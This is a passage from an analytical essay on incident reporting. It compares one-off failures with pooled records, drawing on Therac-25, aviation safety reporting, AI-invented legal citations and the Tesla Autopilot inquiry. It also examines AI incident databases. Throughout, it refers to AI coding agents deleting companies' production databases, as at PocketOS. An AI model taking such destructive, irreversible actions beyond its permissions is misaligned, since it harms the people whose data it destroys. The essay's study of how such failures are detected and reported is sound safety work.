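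The contractor experiment by Longoni and colleagues may come closest to what happens after a real deletion. A short note saying that the next algorithm was different almost eliminated transference. Companies offer a similar reason when they blame a failure on a misconfigured role or an unusually powerful token, and readers find their own when they notice that their firm has fresher backups. This would suggest that people generalise from AI failures by default, and stop when given a reason to think the next case is different. But the experiment supports the second claim only for imaginary government algorithms, and its note was unusually blunt. A real company's explanation would probably persuade fewer people, especially if they distrusted the company.

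This would also make the accuracy of the explanation important. Participants in the experiment could not check whether the algorithms really differed, and they largely accepted the note. The same note would have misled them if both states had bought the same product.

### Comparing one story with a pooled record

The most useful experiment for judging whether incident databases can change minds would compare people who read about one AI failure with people who read a pooled record of similar failures. None of the experiments above does this, though some come close. Longoni and colleagues told participants in the unemployment experiments that 35–40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average, and transference still appeared, but that figure covered calculations in general and did not compare algorithms with people. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, near-miss information changed people's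 choices even though everyone had the same failure data, which is a reason to doubt that figures cancel out the effect of a story.

Researchers could recruit people who run coding agents at work and divide them into three groups. The first would read only about the deletion at PocketOS. The second would also read a list of similar deletions at other firms, and the third would read all of this and learn how many sessions had passed without a loss. Everyone would then estimate the risk at their own firm and at other firms, decide whether to spend part of a real budget on tighter permissions, and say whether they would support mandatory reporting.

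If people dismiss a failure because they have seen only one, the list should raise their estimates for both their own firm and other firms. If they already generalise too much, learning the number of clean sessions should lower both estimates. If the list raises only the estimate for other firms, pooling reports will not be enough to make people change their own set-ups.

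## Failures in aviation and medicine that looked isolated until reports were shared

Nobody has run that experiment, but something similar has happened in cancer treatment and in aviation. In both cases, people who knew of one failure attributed it to local causes, while someone else had information that might have changed their minds.

### Six overdoses from eleven machines

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died as a result. No government officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*. Most of what the public knows comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner,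 1993), which reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

Doses below are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads.

| Accident | Estimated dose | What AECL told the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The machine could not fail in the way the hospital's physicist suggested |
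| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A switch had probably failed, and a new design made the machine far safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible; perhaps the patient had had an electric shock |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Up to about 25,000 | At first, that AECL could not reproduce the fault |
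| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | After a week of hardware checks, that the software had a new fault |

After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without first spreading the beam. AECL's engineers said no, and the other hospitals heard nothing about it.

AECL took the Hamilton accident more seriously. It told regulators and users about a problem, but its letter to American users did not mention that a patient had been hurt. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, so they settled on a faulty switch as the likely cause and redesigned the part. AECL then told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, while admitting to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had gone wrong.

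That claim misled the staff at Yakima. When a patient developed a burn in parallel stripes, they considered whether the slotted trays that shape the beam had caused it, but somebody had already thrown them away. They learned that she slept with a heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires did not match the stripes. In January 1986 they wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the promised improvement in safety.

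The Yakima staff reasoned sensibly from what they knew, since a single odd burn on a machine with supposedly no similar cases probably does have a local cause. But AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had sued it three months before it replied to Yakima. AECL may not have been lying, because *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (Huff, 2003) found no evidence that news of the Marietta case ever reached the AECL staff who handled later accidents. A company can receive every report and still treat each one as isolated if nobody has the job of comparing them.

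### How the cases came together

At Tyler, the machine had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there. During that accident, it stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she usually did, and the machine fired again. Operators had learned to ignore such stops because they were routine, with a therapist at another clinic reporting about 40 on some days. The engineers Vaughan studied had come to accept damaged seals in much the same way.

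Three weeks later the same operator saw the same message with another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her to repeat exactly what she had typed. They found that the overdose occurred only if she corrected an entry very quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast they had to type.

In X-ray mode the machine used an electron beam roughly 100 times as strong as in electron mode, and equipment on a turntable converted it into a safe beam of X-rays. Both Tyler accidents began when the operator entered X-ray by mistake and then changed it to electron. One part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position, but another had stopped checking for changes during a delay of about eight seconds and kept the X-ray settings. Each patient received the strong beam without the equipment that made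 it safe.

The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. During set-up, the software used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and it skipped the check when the counter read zero. A byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero.

Leveson and Turner establish a software fault for only these three overdoses, and the fault at Tyler was different from the one at Yakima. An archive that grouped cases by programming error would have separated the two sites, although both used a machine that relied on software for safety where earlier machines had independent hardware. One of those earlier machines, the Therac-20, contained the same error that caused the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew as often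 as three times a week whenever new students began to use it. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist there traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing entries. The hardware had been blocking the dangerous beam, so each blown fuse was a near miss that nobody had recognised.

Users learned most of this from one another. They formed a group in 1986, and at its first meeting they complained that AECL gave them incomplete information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. The FDA, which had first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department, had already rejected AECL's warning letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger.

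After the 1987 accident, the staff at Yakima recognised the striped burn they had seen on a patient a year earlier, re-examined her and concluded that she too had received an overdose. In February the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. In March the users, the regulators and AECL reviewed all six accidents together and reached agreement in a day. The final repairs included independent hardware safeguards, and Huff writes that hospitals reported no further accidents with the refitted machines.

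Sharing reports made the pattern obvious, but one accident was enough to find the remedy. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic, who had studied only the accident there, recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canada's regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not agree to install one until 1987, after four more overdoses.

Manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA, but the law did not require hospitals to report them to anyone until Congress changed it in 1990. Huff cites a 1986 government study which found that 99% of injuries from medical devices never reached the FDA, and that hospitals told manufacturers about only 51% of problems. AECL therefore probably had the most complete record of Therac-25 injuries, and it also had the most to lose by publishing it. A company that sells an AI agent is in a similar position if its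 customers report failures to it and not to one another.

### A warning that stopped at one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. When it was 44 nautical miles from the airport, a controller cleared it for the approach without setting a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, and the aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

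The crew had looked at the chart several times. Its overhead view showed that 1,800 feet was safe only closer to the airport, but its side view left out the higher minimums farther away. The captain noticed a 3,400-foot minimum but decided it did not apply to his route. He believed controllers would not clear a flight for approach until it was past all obstacles, while the controllers believed terrain was the pilots' responsibility.

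About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They realised it only when they reviewed the chart on the ground. They reported it to a company programme that had begun that January and promised not to punish or identify anyone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The board did not name the airline, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United.

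United investigated by contacting staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, at the Dulles control tower. It came to believe that controllers would in future clear flights closer to the airport and watch them on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline decided it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. The notice told them to check other minimum altitudes before descending.

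The test with other pilots was weaker than it looked. If one pilot in ten would misread a chart, five pilots chosen at random would still all read it correctly about 59% of the time. United was right to warn its crews, but it had little reason to think that only they were in danger.

The notice might have saved Flight 514 if TWA's pilots had seen it, since it addressed their mistake directly. But TWA already knew that unclear approach clearances could lead to disaster, and had written to the FAA to say so in 1970. The US Air Force had raised similar concerns in 1967. The FAA sent controllers a warning in December 1970 and cancelled it six months later. At the hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses said they had not known that pilots might misunderstand the phrase. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing factor. United's report reached the local tower but apparently not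 the people who could change the procedure, and those people had not acted on earlier warnings.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Witnesses at the same hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA announced a programme that would accept reports of these conditions without penalising the people who sent them. The FAA then asked NASA to run the programme, because NASA neither enforces aviation rules nor investigates accidents. The programme, which the FAA funds, opened in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

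Anyone in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes how the original system handled these reports. Staff passed reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the names attached. For all other reports, an analyst could contact the reporter for missing details, then removed the identifying information and returned it to the reporter. NASA kept no names. If a report described an urgent hazard, NASA alerted the FAA or another body able to act.

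Under current rules, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a regulation, but it will generally not impose a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation cannot use it. The protection gives pilots a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, many of which nobody else would notice.

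The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, and more than 99% of the reporters gave their names. One early alert concerned a misunderstanding much like the one that led to the crash of Flight 514. Controllers had issued new altitudes to flights descending towards Philadelphia, and pilots could not tell whether an earlier restriction still applied. The FAA reminded controllers to state clearly whether it did.

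NASA sent 130 alerts in those months and had answers to 108 of them by mid-August. Seventy of the answers described action to fix the problem, but in 19 of those cases the work had begun before the alert arrived. The alerts therefore prompted action in at most 51 cases, which is still a good result from a few hundred reports a month.

The system is now far larger. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The system generally receives over 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026.

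### What the reports cannot show

Those numbers, like counts of deleted databases, are a poor measure of how often failures happen. Because reporting is voluntary, the system's managers warn researchers not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a separate voluntary scheme, faced the same uncertainty when regulatory violations in its reports fell in 2025. It suggested that safety might have improved, but also that fewer employees might be taking part, according to AIN (2025). In a later review, ACSF (2026) described its data as good for showing where risk is concentrated but not for measuring how much risk has changed.

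NASA does not check whether reports are true. Its *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA's job is to pass information to authorities who can investigate. It is also hard to tell how much the system has improved safety. The 1996 newsletter says that it had saved lives "without any doubt", but the 2026 anniversary issue calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The later statement is easier to defend, because nobody can separate the effect of the reports from the effect of equipment required after Flight 514. The FAA made airliners carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and it also changed the rules for approach clearances. Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* credits those devices and their successors with much of the fall in fatal accidents.

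### What happened when hospitals copied aviation

From about 2000, health services in several countries built large reporting systems modelled on aviation's. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argues that they collected reports as aviation did but neglected to investigate them. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and often treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. In aviation, by his account, reports mainly help people notice new or poorly understood risks, which specialists then investigate and organisations work together to fix. A hospital that collects thousands of reports but has few investigators may learn less than one that has time to study fifty.

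Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015). They found some cases in which reports had led hospitals to change how they worked, but little evidence that patients did better as a result.

Landrigan and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state that had put unusual effort into patient safety. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant improvement between 2002 and 2007. The results suggest that a decade of attention to medical error had not produced a large, quick reduction in harm, though they don't isolate the effect of reporting because the hospitals were trying many things at once.

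Staff also leave most harm unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had missed 86% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Counting reports is therefore a poor way to measure a hospital's safety, but even a few reports can be useful. Three Therac-25 reports, read together in February 1986, would have been enough to contradict AECL's letter to Yakima.

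### Who has to hold the reports, and who has to act

These histories suggest that an independent body should hold the reports. AECL had a commercial reason to believe its machine was safe. United had less to hide, but it was responsible only for its own crews and had no routine way to warn TWA's. NASA had no airline to defend and could compare reports from all of them.

People who report incidents need protection mainly when they are describing their own mistakes. Still and Hager pressed AECL without a promise of immunity, but neither had caused an overdose. The United crew had nearly flown into a mountain, and they might not have told anyone if their company hadn't promised them immunity.

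Somebody also has to investigate the reports, preferably somebody without a stake in the answer. AECL examined the Hamilton machine but fixed a switch that was probably not the cause. Hager found the Tyler fault by working with the operator until they could reproduce it. A reporting scheme for AI agents, which several researchers have proposed, would need people with the time and access to investigate failures this way.

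Even a good investigation needs an organisation that can require changes. The Hamilton consultant identified a useful safeguard within two months, but AECL left it out for more than a year. Both the Air Force and TWA had warned the FAA before Flight 514 crashed. NASA's system makes such warnings harder to miss, but NASA cannot order the FAA to act on them.

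## Two AI problems that institutions recognised after cases were counted

Institutions have recognised at least two AI problems after cases were counted. A law lecturer in Paris began listing court decisions about legal citations that AI had made up, though he could not make anyone report a case or act on one. The US road safety regulator, by contrast, could demand crash records from Tesla and press it to recall its cars. Neither problem involved an agent deleting data, but both began with a failure that had an obvious person to blame.

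### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023 two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database kept by Paris lecturer Damien Charlotin, the judge was punishing them for misleading the court afterwards as well as for the original mistake.

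The case was easy to explain as the fault of two lawyers who had failed to check their work and then made things worse. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that he suspected the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Mata was one of several similar cases by June 2023. Charlotin's database now includes at least four other incidents from the ten weeks before the ruling, in Brazil, Australia, England and the US state of Maine, but nobody had collected them at the time. Three of them involved people representing themselves.

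The case also showed that a fake opinion could enter legal databases through a court's own ruling. Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an exhibit. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then added its full text with links to the cases it cited, and some of those links led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

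### Charlotin's list

Charlotin was teaching a class about the limits of language models in April 2025 when he realised there was little data on invented citations. He told Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that he wanted to find out whether they "were actually an issue". He finds cases through referrals, searches and automated extraction.

The database includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on material an AI had made up. The decision must discuss this in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

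The totals below come from Charlotin's page, Willison, Robert, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 1 July 2025 | 160 |
| 29 December 2025 | About 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

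About two thirds of the October total came from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. This also weakens Willison's original idea, because most of the people making this mistake were unlikely to follow news about lawyers.

Other counts suggest that the growth is not a result of Charlotin searching harder for cases. Lexis and Westlaw now attach a warning to any decision that discusses invented citations. In early June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases. A British barrister keeps a separate UK list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

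### What courts did with the count

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. In the clearest use of the database by a senior court, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) cited Charlotin's figure of 239 cases involving American lawyers in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* and wrote that the problem was "getting worse". She added that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

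The count supported that last point as no single decision could. Any one lawyer might plausibly not have known that AI invents cases, but after 239 published decisions the court could reasonably expect every lawyer to know.

But the Fifth Circuit already had a subcommittee studying the problem by spring 2024, a year before the database existed, because of Mata and other reports. The subcommittee drafted a rule that would have required everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments objected that existing rules already required accuracy, so the court dropped the idea and posted a reminder instead. In Fletcher, the court again used powers it already had.

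Florida changed its rules so that, since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and judges can punish those who get it wrong. Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) cites neither Charlotin's database nor any other count, although the change is sometimes taken as a response to the growing number of cases. The court refers to the "demonstrated risks" of generative AI and says it mainly wanted one statewide rule to replace the differing orders that local courts had issued. It also barred those courts from requiring people to disclose that they had used AI. The local judges who issued the earlier orders may have seen Charlotin's figures or simply met the problem in their own courtrooms.

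Courts also pool cases in an older way, by citing earlier decisions. By June 2026, other courts had cited Mata 289 times, according to Lexis. A judge who comes across an invented citation can look up what Castel did and why, so one well-explained decision can shape hundreds of later ones. Companies whose agents delete data do not routinely look up and cite one another's failures in this way.

### Whether courts had simply begun to look

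This count, like a count of deleted databases, can rise because of more use, more errors or more detection. Use and detection have probably both increased.

AI use is now common in legal work. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in two Californian counties (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, 2026). In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

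Courts and opposing lawyers also have more reason to check citations. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers have learned to ask for reimbursement when they expose a fake one. In one Illinois case, a firm and its partner had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them. Charlotin may also find a larger share of the decisions than he did at first, because people refer cases to a well-known database.

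Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The database's start date cannot explain that jump by itself, because written decisions stay on record and Charlotin could search back through them. But if a judge in 2024 did not check a citation, there is no decision to find, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from worse filings and how much from judges checking citations more closely.

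Court briefs usually stay on file, so researchers could draw a random sample from each year since 2023 and check every citation by the same method. They would learn how many briefs contain invented material and what share of it the courts missed. Doing the same for deleted databases would be much harder, because nobody keeps a public archive of AI agents' sessions.

The same uncertainty applies to the recent fall in cases, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. But Robert's figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years, while the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since then, roughly a quarter of the pre-2026 total. If he has yet to find the same share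 of third-quarter cases, the true figure for that quarter is about 500, and there may have been no fall since the first quarter.

Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. In Fletcher, about five months passed between the brief and the fine, so a model released in the autumn would have had little effect on cases decided that autumn. Courts might also be catching a smaller share of the errors. Elrod wrote that AI now often produces false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than cases that do not exist.

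Charlotin has concluded that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Elrod was looking at an earlier version of the same list when she wrote that the problem was getting worse. They don't necessarily disagree, because a problem can grow quickly and still affect a small proportion of filings. Charlotin's view is more credible because he has developed a tool that detects invented citations, which would give him a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

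### Autopilot before the inquiry

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), faulted both the driver and the car for not spotting the truck. It criticised the way Tesla marketed Autopilot but closed its investigation without seeking a recall, according to AgriNews (2023).

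In January 2017 NHTSA also reported that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had become almost 40% less frequent in Teslas after Autosteer was installed. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, a reanalysis based on data that its researchers had to sue to obtain, concludes that this claim was not well-founded. The problem was the mileage recorded when Autosteer was installed. A crash rate based on bad mileage figures can mislead people more than a bare count of crashes, because it appears to account for the amount of driving.

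### From eleven crashes to 956

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. South China Morning Post's *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot* quotes one possible explanation, that emergency vehicles may look unlike anything in the data Tesla used to train its software.

NHTSA then gathered many more cases through a standing order that required carmakers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and through detailed data requests to Tesla and its competitors. By June 2022 it had 191 reports of crashes between Teslas on Autopilot and ordinary vehicles, compared with 16 involving emergency vehicles, the kind that had prompted the inquiry. Flashing lights could not explain most of these crashes. That month NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to a fuller engineering analysis.

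NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 446 crashes, investigators studied video, data recorders and the cars' logs. For the other 510, which had come in under the reporting order, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, along with some videos and logs.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half of the crashes. In 165 the other vehicle was at fault, and in 131 there was too little data to judge. Others involved a different Tesla system, or Autopilot was not fully in use. The remaining 467 fall into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface. In 111, it left the road after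 the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer, often with the cruise control still running.

An inattentive driver would have been a good explanation for any one of the frontal crashes. In 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, it was at least five seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks that they were paying attention. One driver might have fooled the checks, but they are not working if so many drivers pass them and then fail to react.

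NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and found Tesla to be an outlier. Autopilot did a lot of the driving, but its checks on the driver were weak. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. The name also suggested that the driver was not in control. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that this gap had led to foreseeable misuse. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which this misuse appeared to play a role.

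NHTSA based its finding on a mechanism that recurred across hundreds of crashes. It had little evidence about the journeys that ended safely, and it did not need to show that cars on Autopilot crash more often than other cars.

### The gaps that NHTSA admitted

NHTSA could not have calculated a reliable crash rate. Tesla learns about many crashes automatically, but only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. It mostly receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about this way.

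Most other carmakers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so they probably miss even more. When NHTSA first published reports under its order, in June 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 (69.6%) of the driver-assistance crashes, according to Streetsblog USA (2022). Some of that share reflects how many Teslas with such systems were on the road and how much data they send back to the company. NHTSA wrote that it had not relied on a simple comparison of counts, and had also examined how avoidable each crash was.

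### The recall and its aftermath

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. It did not agree with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings through a software update, Electrek (2024) reports. In the filing, Tesla insists that the driver is responsible for the car at all times, but concedes that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Both Tesla and NHTSA described the problem as misuse, but NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which makes it something a designer should plan for.

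On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the inquiry and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. When NHTSA's testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

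NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, nearly 99%, by the end of 2025. The figure does not measure whether the update made the cars safer, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the remedy by early December 2026.

Under the reporting order, carmakers must report some crashes within one day of learning about them and others within five. NHTSA began an audit after it found that Tesla had sent some reports "several months or more" after the crash, according to E&E News' *NHTSA investigating why Tesla reported crashes late*. The delay apparently came from how Tesla collected data, a problem the company says it has fixed. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA complaining of "dangerous gaps" in its data on automated driving.

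In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in NHTSA's records. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. NHTSA redacts parts of those records, so the public can learn less from them than from Charlotin's database, where most entries lead to a court's published reasons.

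### What counting changed in each case

| | Invented citations | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the cases | One researcher, helped by referrals | A regulator |
| Compulsory reporting | No, but many court decisions are public | Yes |
| What no single case could show | Courts' warnings had not stopped the practice, and ignorance was no longer a good excuse | Drivers who passed Tesla's checks kept failing to react |
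| Time taken | 2 years 8 months from Mata to Fletcher | About 7 years from the first death to the recall; 2 years 4 months from the start of the inquiry |
| What changed | Warnings on legal databases, some larger fines, a Florida rule that cites no count | New software in about two million cars |
| Fewer failures? | Possibly, in 2026 | Unknown |

Counting cases made more difference to the Autopilot inquiry than to the response to invented citations. NHTSA had investigated a fatal crash in 2016 and sought no recall, but it reached a different conclusion once it could compare hundreds of crashes. At least one senior court had recognised the risk of invented citations before anyone published a count, and Charlotin's list mainly let judges say how common the problem had become.

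NHTSA could also demand logs and video from Tesla, so its investigators could study how crashes happened. Charlotin has no such power and usually has only what a judge chose to write down. Even with compulsory reporting, NHTSA took more than two years to get from eleven crashes to a recall.

There is no good evidence in either case that official recognition reduced the number of failures. The Autopilot update reached nearly every car, but within months NHTSA doubted its effect. Judges have imposed some heavy penalties for invented citations, including a $15,500 fine in Oregon in December 2025, but Vaquill puts the median sum in American cases involving lawyers at $3,000. If citations have improved, and Charlotin is right about the reason, the companies that make AI models did more to improve them than the courts did by fining lawyers.

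Those companies could use better information about which products fail, but the list rarely provides it. Only 117 of Vaquill's 587 American entries involving lawyers name the AI tool. Courts were deciding what to do about the person who signed the document, and they could usually do that without finding out which model had generated the fake case.

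## What public registries and surveys of AI incidents show

Court decisions usually identify the person who signed a faulty document but not the AI tool that wrote it. Public registries of AI incidents aim to record the system as well, and they cover failures of every kind, including deleted databases. A registry can show that a failure has happened many times, which is evidence against treating it as a one-off. It is much less reliable for estimating how often the failure happens, because its contents depend heavily on where people looked.

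### Two archives built on news

The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the system worked in 2025. A small language model discarded groups that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one labelled the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then labelled each article separately, and the event took the majority label. For example, an event first labelled an incident became a hazard if two of its three articles were labelled hazards. Another model wrote a title and summary from the top three articles, then compared the summary with the ten most similar ones in the archive to check whether the event was new.

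The model wrote the summary for the PocketOS entry when the entry was added. This may be why the entry mentions data loss but not the recovery, which Crane announced three days after the deletion.

By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring. Many of them are not events in the ordinary sense. Of the nine entries dated 2 December, five reported somebody's warning or advice, such as Elon Musk's warning about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes. The prime minister's talk does not seem to meet the OECD's definition of a hazard.

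Duplicates inflate the total further. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because people submit its reports and editors check them. But it depends on a small group. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received by spring 2026, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The database's incident ID numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November, compared with a total of 1,460 incidents in the spring.

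One editor's curiosity can change what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added between May and July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos about an election there and searched back through the local press. The group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse gained only 11 incidents in the same period. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also be added years after they happen, and one of the 148 is a wrongful arrest from 2021.

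Before an incident reaches either archive, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI caused it, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The archive then has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters whose effects multiply. If half of all deletions passed each of the six filters, only about 1.6% would end up in the archive:

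0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

Pass rates also differ by type of harm. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who complains loudly is likely to get through the filters, while slow or hard-to-trace harm to people with few resources is not. Lemkin and Crane fit the first description well. If a developer loses an afternoon's work and blames a typing mistake, the incident drops out at the second filter.

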